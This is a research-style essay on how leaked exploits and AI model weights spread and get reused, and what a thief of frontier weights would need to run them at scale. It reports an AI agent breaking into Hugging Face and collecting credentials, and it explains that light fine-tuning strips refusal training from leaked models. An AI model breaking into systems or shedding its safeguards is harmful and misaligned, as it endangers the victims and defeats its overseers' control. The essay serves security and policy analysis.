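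Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen looked for matching details unrelated to the flaw. Both exploits named a window "h" and contained the same pair of Asian characters, which made no sense to speakers of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Neither detail affected how the exploit worked, so copying was the only likely reason they matched.

Jian's core is dated October 2014, and the complete tool is dated May 2015. The Equation Group files that later leaked date from mid-2013. If APT31 captured them after that, it needed at most about sixteen months to make its own version, though it might have captured an earlier copy. Jian remained useful until March 2017, when Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited after the American arms maker Lockheed Martin reported an attack.

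APT31 doesn't seem to have fully understood what it had copied. Jian contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw Jian exploited. One of its internal messages referred to an "overflow", which is a different kind of error. The programmers had also started changing how the code numbered versions of Windows, but stopped halfway, apparently because they were afraid of breaking it.

Jian worked despite all of this. Soviet engineers copying the V-2 had to replace German alloys without knowing why the Germans had chosen them, whereas APT31 could leave any code it didn't understand unchanged. A thief can likewise run a weight file without knowing what any of the numbers do.

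### Public leaks

When a tool leaks publicly, the date of the capture is known, so the delay before reuse is easier to measure. Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. On 5 July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its internal files, including a zero-day exploit for Adobe's Flash Player, which most web browsers then used to play video. By 7 July criminals had added the exploit to several *exploit kits*, which are packages that check a visitor's device and use whichever exploit fits. Adobe issued a patch on 8 July. The kits' owners already had websites, victims and a way to make money, so they only had to add the new exploit.

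The Shadow Brokers' release of 14 April 2017 included EternalBlue, an Equation Group exploit for Windows. Four weeks later, on 12 May, EternalBlue helped the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world, locking files and demanding payment. The US government later blamed North Korea. Symantec describes many attackers rushing to deploy the leaked tools, so WannaCry was probably not the first reuse, only the most destructive up to then. A later attack, NotPetya, also used leaked tools. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack at billions of dollars, while Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's at hundreds of millions.

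Microsoft had issued a patch for EternalBlue on 14 March, two months before WannaCry. Even earlier, on 8 January, the Shadow Brokers had published a list of their files that made clear they held this family of exploits. WannaCry spread anyway because a great many organisations hadn't installed the patch.

At the end of March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its program for writing software with AI. Within days programmers had released rewrites in other programming languages. The Soviet clones of IBM's computers had taken about seven years, but the rewrites needed no physical parts, and AI tools did much of the work.

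The leak did not include the model weights, which stayed on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code sends requests to a model and acts on the answers, for example by editing a file or running a test. Anyone using a rewrite therefore still needed a model, which leaked weights would have provided.

### Coruna and DarkSword

Two kits for breaking into iPhones spread much further in 2025 and 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes the older one, which contains 23 exploits and works on versions of iOS released from September 2019 to December 2023. Google's researchers first saw parts of it in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial sites to steal from visitors'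 cryptocurrency wallets.

Three unrelated users therefore had the kit within a year. The second user delivered exactly the same exploits as the first. The criminals mainly had to add a program for stealing money and some websites to attract victims. The code came with extensive explanatory notes in native English.

*Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, as saying that Coruna cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled tools attributed to the US government. Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of Coruna.

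How Coruna got out is unclear, but Google's researchers suspect a market in second-hand exploits. Some of its users may therefore have bought it from someone entitled to sell it, which would not be capture. But insiders do steal such tools. In February 2026 an American court sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager at a defence contractor, to 87 months in prison. Williams stole eight exploit components and sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. SecurityWeek's *Ex-US Defense Contractor Executive Jailed for Selling Exploits to Russia* dates the thefts from April 2022 to June 2025.

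The newer kit, DarkSword, followed a similar path and then leaked publicly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, published on 18 March 2026, reports that several groups used it from November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Schneier's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) notes that a version appeared online about a week after DarkSword was identified. By August, seven or eight independent groups were using the leaked code, according to Antipov's article on a Russian security site, *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп* (2026).

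By the autumn these kits were in mass use. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, describe a criminal operation that spread both kits through online advertisements, using more than 480 web domains between May and November and targeting over 47 countries. The operators hadn't written either kit; they contributed skill in advertising. ThreatRoundup's *3,821 Philippine Casino Sites Hide an iPhone Exploit Frame* (2026) reports another campaign, in which thousands of gambling sites began sending iPhones to the kits on 10 November. By then, ordinary thieves accounted for three quarters of iPhone spyware infections, according to Antipov (2026) in *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов*.

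| Captured software | Capture or leak | Known reuse | Work that reuse took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit behind Jian | Unknown, by October 2014 | Clone dated October 2014, in use from 2015 | Rebuilding the exploit from captured files |
| Equation Group backdoor | Unknown, by March 2016 | Buckeye, 31 March 2016 | A new installer and a second flaw |
| Hacking Team's Flash exploit | 5 July 2015 | Criminals, about 2 days later | Adding it to existing kits |
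| EternalBlue | 14 April 2017 | WannaCry, 4 weeks later | Building self-spreading ransomware around it |
| Coruna | Unknown | Suspected Russian spies by summer 2025, criminals by the end of the year | New websites and a program to steal money |
| DarkSword | Public leak in March 2026 | Seven or eight groups by August | Mostly finding victims |
| Claude Code source | End of March 2026 | Rewrites within days | Rewriting the code, largely with AI |

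### From patch to exploitation

A patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, write an exploit and use it on people who haven't updated. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time from a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 44 days in 2020 and early 2021, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. By 2025 Mandiant's average was below zero, which means exploitation typically began before there was a patch.

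The average is negative mostly because so many of the flaws attackers exploit are zero-days. But the fall from two months to five days left organisations that install updates once a month exposed for much of the time.

The time between the patch and the last victim is still very long, because old exploits stay profitable as long as enough people have old phones. Apple patched one of Coruna's main flaws on 22 January 2024, over a year before Google's researchers first saw the kit, and criminals were still using Coruna in November 2026. On 30 November, WhatsApp announced that it would require users of vulnerable iPhones to update iOS to keep using the app, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026).

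AI tools should shorten the first interval, because attackers can use them to study a patch and carry out the attack faster. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes 15 programs that let AI agents find vulnerable systems and break into them with little human involvement, which can reduce the time and expertise an intrusion takes. Criminals who reused Coruna also seem to have used AI, since some comments in their wallet-stealing program read as if a language model had written them.

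*Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026) finds that, so far, smaller and newer extortion groups are experimenting with AI attack programs, while partners of leading gangs such as Akira and Qilin are conspicuously absent. One of the newer groups ran its AI tool from a server that researchers could tie to the group's public website, so a tool that makes break-ins easier doesn't necessarily help its user hide.

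### What still slowed reuse

The Russian broker who bought Williams's stolen components also agreed to make regular payments for follow-on support. The broker evidently needed knowledge that didn't come with the code and that Williams could supply. Coruna's notes provided some of the same kind of help for free. Researchers quoted in TechNadu's *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Kit Newer Version Leaks on GitHub* said DarkSword took no specialised expertise to run, and people using a leaked tool that simple have hardly any need to buy such help.

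Exploits also work only on certain software versions, so a thief who takes one has to keep finding others as people update their phones. Coruna works on iOS versions up to 17.2.1 and DarkSword on 18.4 to 18.7, so neither works on the versions in between. MoldyRoost's operators used a program that checked each phone's version and chose a kit. Their code named a third kit, to fill the gap that Coruna left, and a fourth for phones patched against DarkSword, but some of the files for these two were missing from the copy that Roshan and Stein found.

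Operators' skill also mattered. The first group Google's researchers saw using DarkSword, in Saudi Arabia, made mistakes in the code that chose an exploit, so some phones were sent an exploit meant for a different version of iOS. Customers of a Turkish surveillance company used the same kit with the right exploit for each version and concealed it better. The suspected Russian group started later than both but had an older edition that did not cover iOS 18.7.

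These obstacles are like the ones that delayed the copying of aircraft and bombs, but much smaller. The operators of the Saudi campaign lost some victims because of bad code, and they released a corrected or extended version within days or weeks. A Soviet factory that couldn't roll the right sheet metal couldn't fix the problem that quickly.

### Why weights have no patch

Apple can make Coruna useless without recovering the stolen copies, because its exploits depend on iPhone flaws that Apple can fix. In the Philippine casino campaign, visitors whose phones ran iOS 26 received no exploit.

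A stolen model runs on the thief's own computers and doesn't depend on a flaw that its developer can repair. The developer can retrain or withdraw the version it sells, but neither changes the thief's copy. Makers of some physical equipment can disable a stolen machine remotely, but only if the machine contacts them, and an unprotected weight file can be used without any such contact.

Using an exploit also risks revealing it. Jian worked for more than two years, until Lockheed Martin noticed an attack, which led to a patch. This risk gives spies a reason to save their best exploits for important targets. By contrast, someone with a stolen model can query it all day without revealing anything to outsiders, and its answers don't get worse with use.

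Defenders can still patch the software a stolen model might attack. If the model is good at finding flaws, its developer can run it on important programs first and report what it finds, so that the flaws can be fixed before the thief exploits them. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this sort of resilience, and it could be very effective while the developer has more chips than the thief. But each patch removes only one flaw. MoldyRoost's operators needed someone to supply new exploits when the old ones stopped working, whereas the thief of a sufficiently capable model could use it to find more flaws and write new exploits. Patches also don't prevent uses that don't involve a software flaw, such as writing convincing scams or sorting through the results of mass surveillance.

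## What happened when model weights leaked or were released

Outsiders have obtained the weights of several AI models since 2022, through break-ins, leaks and deliberate releases. The stolen and leaked models were all less capable than the best of their day. These cases are good evidence of how fast a model spreads, but not of how much damage the theft of a leading model would do.

### The record of theft

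An image model belonging to NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories and pictures, began circulating online after a break-in in October 2022. Anlatan (2022), the company behind NovelAI, confirmed this in a takedown notice that November to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The company complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, public theft of weights as of December 2025.

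The two are consistent if the report's statement covers only leading models. The statement appears in a passage about expensive closed models, while NovelAI's model was a small company's adaptation of Stable Diffusion, a free image model. Anlatan's first announcement of the breach also mentioned only software and source code. A more exact statement would be that nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading developer.

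That still seems to be true after the incidents of 2026, though some headlines suggest otherwise. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code Leak* (2026) describes two incidents, neither of which exposed the weights. In one, networks of accounts extracted Claude's abilities by asking it questions, and in the other, Claude Code was published by accident. Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026) reports that in May attackers got into two OpenAI employees' devices through a compromised software library and took some credentials, but OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached its intellectual property. OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026) describes a hacker who broke into the music generator Suno and exposed its source code and customer data.

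In July an AI agent broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and collected credentials over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI later said the agent was its own, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*.

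Officials have been more concerned with distillation. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of using it on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Chris Meserole also chose distillation as the threat to describe to Congress. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, through which six large AI companies privately share information about threats, so he might well hear of a theft of model weights. But he probably wouldn't reveal one at a public hearing.

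### NovelAI, 2022

NovelAI launched its image generator on 3 October 2022 and was breached three days later. Many hobbyists were already running Stable Diffusion at home with a free program by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. After the leak, the developer made the program compatible with NovelAI's files by adding support for *hypernetworks*, small add-on networks that alter a model's style.

*新闻* ("News"), a Chinese users' log on novelai.dev, records that by 10 October the program would start on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory. A day later, a new setting brought its pictures close to those of the official service. Outsiders had therefore more or less matched a commercial product on home computers within five days of the breach.

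The head of Stability AI, which had released Stable Diffusion, accused AUTOMATIC1111 of stealing code. The developer replied that the code came from older, openly published work, refused to remove the feature, and was banned from the Stable Diffusion community's chat server. By 19 October, download links for the model were failing, and users asked one another to set up mirrors. Anlatan's November notice, eight weeks after the breach, listed one repository and 23 copies of it, many with "lowvram" in their names because they offered a version for graphics cards with little memory. That month hobbyists also began sharing Anything V3, a popular image model that users widely believed to contain parts of NovelAI's model.

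### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running them but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to all the weights. Anyone with suitable chips could then use Meta's code to run the models.

On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a MacBook. The model had about 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Gerganov's program used a technique called *quantisation* to store each weight in about half a byte, which cut the file to around 4 gigabytes and reduced quality only slightly. Within days, others had the model running on a phone and, extremely slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer that costs less than $100.

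The first well-known derived model, Stanford University's Alpaca, appeared on 13 March. The Stanford team trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, so that it followed instructions instead of just continuing text. This cost less than $600. The team published the examples and the training code but not Alpaca's weights, and hobbyists made their own versions within days. Meta sent takedown notices, which did little to stop the LLaMA weights from circulating.

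### Miqu, 2024

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral, a French AI developer, sold only as an online service. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader consider giving credit, but didn't demand the model's removal.

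The uploader had already quantised Miqu for llama.cpp, so people with a powerful home computer could run it the day they downloaded it. The full-precision weights never leaked, but within days a user had converted the compressed file back into the usual format for further training. Although the conversion could not restore the lost precision, others built derived models from the converted file.

### Why strangers could run them so quickly

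All three models ran on software that outsiders already had. NovelAI had adapted Stable Diffusion, Mistral had built Miqu from Meta's Llama 2, and Meta had published LLaMA's code, so these cases don't show how long outsiders would need to get a model with an unfamiliar architecture running.

These cases show that most of a model's capability travels with the file, as RAND argued. They give less support to the idea that a thief could go on to build the next model. Hobbyists adapted and merged the leaked models, sometimes very well, but the next generation of general-purpose language models came from organisations with large clusters of chips and people who had trained such models before. Mistral is an example. Two of its three founders had helped to create LLaMA at Meta, which gave them skills that a weight file doesn't contain, and they released their first model in September 2023, about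 five months after starting the company.

Today's models are also much larger. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights, while Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in July 2025, has about a trillion. It uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, which reduces computation, but the computer still has to store the rest. Leading models now usually work as agents through separate software such as Claude Code. A thief who took only the weights would have to replace that software.

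### Open releases in 2025 and 2026

Developers have released many large models since then, and these releases show how fast outsiders can put new weights to use. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, on 20 January 2025. A week later the start-up Unsloth had compressed it from about 720 gigabytes to 131, small enough to run slowly on a well-equipped home computer. On 18 February the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version retrained to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship.

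OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. It had worked with the makers of popular software beforehand, so people could run the smaller model on a good laptop the same day. Eight days later Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell University, published a version of that smaller model that had lost much of its training as a cautious assistant.

| Model | Weights out | Running on home hardware | An early modified version |
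|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | 6 October 2022 | By day 5 | November 2022 |
| LLaMA | 3 March 2023 | Day 7 | Day 10 |
| Miqu | 28 January 2024 | Same day | Within days |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Day 7, compressed | Day 29 |
| gpt-oss (smaller model) | 5 August 2025 | Same day | Day 8 |

Qwen3-Next was slower to spread. Alibaba released it on 11 September 2025 with a new architecture, and llama.cpp did not support it until the end of November, eleven weeks later. People with data-centre chips could use it immediately because Alibaba had prepared other software for them. But the volunteers behind llama.cpp had to write and test code for unfamiliar kinds of calculation, though they could check it against Alibaba's working code. This is probably the closest public parallel to a thief trying to run a stolen model with an unusual architecture, but the thief might have no working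 code to check against. AI systems have become much better at programming since then, so the same work would presumably take less time now.

An organisation with its own chips can start using a newly released model quickly when it has a reason to. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July 2026 break-in with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. According to ElcomSoft, the developer had released GLM-5.2 exactly a month before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Hugging Face's staff used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The month is an upper limit on how long adoption takes, since Hugging Face had no break-in to investigate until July.

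### What happens to safeguards

Once someone else has the weights, the safeguards on the developer's servers no longer apply to that copy. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the developer can no longer update filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the model down.

Leaked or released weights retain the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but studies of many models have confirmed Gekker and colleagues' point that a little further training removes most of it. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even further training on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals.

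Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered information about biological threats out of the text they used to train models. Another 10,000 steps of training on such material did not give the models the missing knowledge, whereas earlier defences had failed after far fewer steps. However, the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information if a user included it in the prompt.

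Durable safeguards are still mostly a research goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists filtering training data as a way towards tamper-resistant models, and notes that nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate the worst a model could do after realistic tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that developers of open-weight models rarely report tamper-resistance measures or tests. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

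OpenAI did publish such tests for gpt-oss. Zhang reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's then-leading closed model on practical biology questions, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. With scores that high, it matters a lot whether the safeguards work.

A stolen closed model may be worse in this respect than an open one. A developer that plans to publish its weights can filter the training data and test what happens when someone tampers with the model, but one that expects to keep them private may rely on filters and monitoring outside the model, which a thief wouldn't take. The thief might also take a version saved before the developer trained the model to refuse any requests.

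### Military use of open models

Armed forces have been slower than hobbyists. In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. They built it by training an early 13-billion-weight Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The paper came sixteen months after Meta announced the first LLaMA models. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but it had no way to enforce them on a copy in Beijing. The paper doesn't show that any military unit used ChatBIT.

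The American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 for military planners, on 4 November 2024, six and a half months after Meta released Llama 3. This time Meta had given permission. In February 2025, the Chinese state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's AI, within weeks of R1's release. Norinco did not have to capture the AI, and unveiling a vehicle is a much earlier step than using it in the field.

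These are the dates of papers and announcements, so they don't reliably show how long a military took to start using a model. It could have been using the model in secret for months before publication, or it might still not be using it. If the longer intervals are typical, most of the delay is probably organisational, because hobbyists had similar models running within a week, whereas a military has to approve the software, secure it and train people to use it.

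### What a secret thief would lack

Someone who downloads an open model also gets instructions, working code and the *tokenizer*, the table that converts text into the numbers a model processes. Thousands of other people are working with the same file and sharing their fixes. After the NovelAI leak, one programmer added a setting that improved everyone's results. A spy agency that has stolen a model can't ask for help on a public forum, and it may not know what settings the developer used or how well the model should perform. A small mistake in the software can make a good model give mediocre answers without causing an obvious failure.

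On the other hand, a state can assign paid engineers to the job, and, as Banerjee argued, someone able to steal the weights has probably stolen the training secrets as well. Such a thief would likely also take the code for running the model. A thief who secretly held both the weights and the code would be in much the same position as the people who downloaded LLaMA, but without a community.

A controlled test could measure how much harder a model is to use when someone has the weights but not the rest of a normal release, much as Livermore once tested what physicists could do without access to secrets. Under tight security, a developer would give an unreleased model with an unfamiliar architecture to three equally skilled teams of outsiders. The first team would get only the weight file, the second would also get the code, and the third would get everything that normally comes with a release.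 The developer would then record how many days each team needed to make its copy match the developer's test scores. If the first team took days, open releases would be a fair guide to what happens after a theft. If it took months but the second team took days, the code would deserve nearly as much protection as the weights.

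## What a thief of frontier weights would still need

To use a stolen model, a thief would also need its architecture and the code that runs it, chips, the software that turns the model into an agent, and staff. A capable thief could probably get most of these within days or months. It is easy to get enough chips to run one copy of the model, but very hard to get enough for a workforce of millions of copies.

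### Architecture and serving code

A weight file stores its numbers in blocks called *tensors*. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, an internet forum thread, one commenter pointed out that the file lists each tensor's size and often a descriptive name, so an engineer can guess much of the layout. The file may not show the *activation function*, the formula each unit applies to its input before passing on the result. If the model uses one standard function throughout, a thief can try each candidate and keep whichever works best. But the commenter thought a leading model had too many tensors for anyone to find the whole architecture by trial and error.

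Another commenter guessed that turning a bare list of named tensors into a working model would take from many person-months to millions of person-years, mostly spent reinventing whatever was new in the architecture. Getting Google's open Gemma model to run properly had taken a fair amount of work, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation. Millions of person-years would make the task impossible in practice, but many person-months is plausible. Volunteers needed eleven weeks to support Qwen3-Next, even though they had working code to check against.

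The same commenter thought the scenario unrealistic because the thieves would probably take important parts of the code as well. A later reply agreed and added that the architecture isn't too hard to work out once you have part of the code. In that case, the delay is probably days or weeks.

A stolen model may run but run inefficiently. The developers of vLLM, free software for running models, tested two DeepSeek models on Nvidia's GB300 chips (vLLM, 2026). The older model, R1, processed input about three times as fast per chip as the newer V3.2. The gap shrank to 8 per cent when the test included generating answers. The developers saw a lot of room to improve how their software handled V3.2. A thief might likewise get an unfamiliar model working and then spend months making it fast.

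Good serving code is increasingly available for free. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model to customers. The code supports both Huawei's chips and Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A thief whose model resembled DeepSeek's could start from this code.

### Chips for one copy

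A hypothetical model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte (eight bits) each, takes up two terabytes. To run it at a useful speed, a thief would need several chips with enough fast memory between them to hold all the weights. Quantising the model to four bits per weight would halve the memory needed for the weights.

| Chip | Memory in a group of eight | Groups for one copy at eight bits | Groups at four bits |
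|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 640 GB | 4 | 2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (2026) | About 1,100 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia GB300 (2025) | 2,304 GB | 1 | 1 |

The GB300 row uses the 288 gigabytes per chip listed in *AI Inference*, a table of Nvidia's test results. The Huawei row uses the chip that Shan and Patel (2026) tested in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. At eight bits, eight GB300s would have about 300 gigabytes left over for keeping track of the text the model is working on. A busy operator might therefore prefer two servers. The arithmetic fits a real deployment in which vLLM's developers ran DeepSeek-R1 on two GB300s, which have 576 gigabytes. The model's 671 billion weights take up about 336 gigabytes at four bits.

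One copy is therefore cheap to run. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates in *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* that a large operator pays about $2.65 an hour to own and run a GB300 chip. At that rate, eight chips cost about $500 a day. A thief would pay more to rent them, but a criminal gang could still afford it and could probably find a server within days.

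A large data centre takes much longer to build. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. According to *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, builders began clearing the land in October 2023 and the first building was working by June 2025. By August 2026, nearly three years after work began, the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and had cost $6.4 billion. Huawei also had the advantage of making its own chips.

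### Agent software

Programs that turn a model into an agent, such as Claude Code, are called *scaffolding*. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of a hacking agent that outperforms the model inside it, partly because the scaffolding helps it find flaws and partly because it can spend a lot of computation trying many attacks.

Scaffolding is probably the easiest of the four inputs to get. DeepSeek designed its V4 model to work with existing agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Rewrites of Claude Code appeared within days of its leak, so a thief could probably get a stolen model working as an agent in a few days. Matching the owner's agent might take longer if the owner trained the model to use private tools.

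### Staff

One or two good engineers can run a single copy of a model, as hobbyists have shown. Running it for millions of users on unfamiliar chips takes a much stronger team. According to Shan and Patel, Huawei had chips but no leading AI laboratory to prove them, while DeepSeek had models and engineers but couldn't buy enough computing power, so each supplied what the other lacked.

DeepSeek and Huawei took time to get DeepSeek's models working on Huawei chips. In 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western chips, and that using Huawei's had delayed the training of its next model. The South China Morning Post reported that in April 2026, within hours of DeepSeek V4's release, Huawei announced that a whole line of its systems was "fully adapted" to the model, but the two companies had prepared for this together. By December DeepSeek was serving large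 numbers of users on Huawei chips. Thieves working for the Chinese state could borrow these companies' engineers and might need only weeks to get a stolen model running on Huawei chips. A state without such a company might need a year or more, or would have to rent Nvidia chips, which more people know how to use.

Training a successor takes different skills. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, but list many kinds of know-how that aren't explicit in a finished model, including methods of cleaning data, training procedures, and the results of experiments on how performance improves with size. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, two years after the theft a thief who had learned nothing new would need eight times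 as much computing power as the owner to train an equally good model.

The thief could try to rediscover the techniques. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. These teams knew the result was possible, as Soviet physicists did after Hiroshima. After working out the method, they still had to train a model, which the same essay estimates took perhaps three months.

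### From one copy to a workforce

Chips handle requests in batches, so one copy of the weights in memory can serve many agents, each with its own task. The number of agents depends on how many tokens the chips can process and how many each agent uses.

For the first figure, SemiAnalysis replays real sessions of AI agents writing software. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, processed 21,708 tokens a second on each Nvidia B300 chip while each user received 90 a second. Most of those tokens came from a *cache*, a store of already processed text that the chip didn't have to process again. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, processed 6,083 tokens a second on the same chip at a lower speed per user, according to Morph's *InferenceX, explained*.

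For the second figure, Milkweed's *Compute as People* cites an older study in which an agent read about 29 million tokens and wrote half a million in eight hours, or roughly 1,020 tokens a second. At that rate, one B300 could support about 21 such agents with DeepSeek's model or six with Kimi. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates more cautiously that a server with eight H200s, an older Nvidia chip, could support about 15 digital workers.

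| Basis of the estimate | Agents per eight-chip server | Servers for 10,000 agents | Servers for 10 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s | About 170 | 59 | 59,000 |
| Kimi K3 on B300s | About 48 | 210 | 210,000 |
| 01.me's estimate for H200s | 15 | 670 | 670,000 |

A company or an intelligence service could run ten thousand agents around the clock for $10 million to $32 million a year, at the costs per token in the two B300 tests. Ten million agents would need between half a million and five million chips and would cost at least $10 billion a year.

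These numbers are rough. Today's agents may use several times as many tokens as older ones, and a leading closed model may be more expensive to run than DeepSeek's. Throughput also depends on how the chips are connected. In SemiAnalysis's test, GB300s in a 72-chip rack each processed four times as many tokens as the B300s. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced worldwide over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. A thief would have at most some of those chips.

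Horinger, one of China's best sites, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, which would support about 150,000 agents at 01.me's rate. If a B300 is worth two and a half H100s, the rate from the DeepSeek test gives nearly 700,000. Either number would be an enormous staff for a company, but small beside China's hundreds of millions of workers. Cottier and Bye (2026) calculate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the site has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A site like Colossus 2 could therefore run about fourteen times as many agents on the same model.

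A Chinese thief wouldn't need smuggled American chips to run the model. Each Huawei Ascend 950DT chip serving DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processes about 26,000 new input tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Including input from the cache, which makes up some 97 per cent, the total is 930,000. Flash is DeepSeek's cheaper model, so one with two trillion weights wouldn't reach these speeds, but they show that Huawei's chips are good enough for a commercial service. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them for inference in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reported in September. How soon it can do so depends on how many Huawei can make.

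### Uses that need few copies and uses that need many

A cyber operation needs few copies of the model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a controlled test at Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each. About two days on the eight-chip server in the example would cost the same. A thief with a better model and a few dozen servers could attack many targets at once, and more copies might add little after the first success.

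A small weapons research team would also have little use for extra copies of a model, because it can only ask so many questions in a day. It would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, which more copies wouldn't supply, just as Fuchs's documents didn't supply plutonium.

Mass surveillance takes more chips. To read 1,000 tokens a day (around 750 words) from each of a billion people, a model would have to process about 11.6 million tokens a second. In a SemiAnalysis test with fixed prompts, a GB300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro handled about 10,000 a second. At that rate, the job would take only about 1,200 chips, or 145 servers. A government could also use a smaller free model for most of the reading and keep the stolen one for the difficult cases.

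An economy needs far more computing power, because most of the benefit comes from having agents in every office and laboratory at the same time. AI research also needs a lot. Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments. Copies of a stolen model doing research would have to share chips with their experiments, so a thief with few chips would soon have more ideas than it could test. This supports Greenblatt's view that computing power will matter more than adaptation or skill once both sides have the same model.

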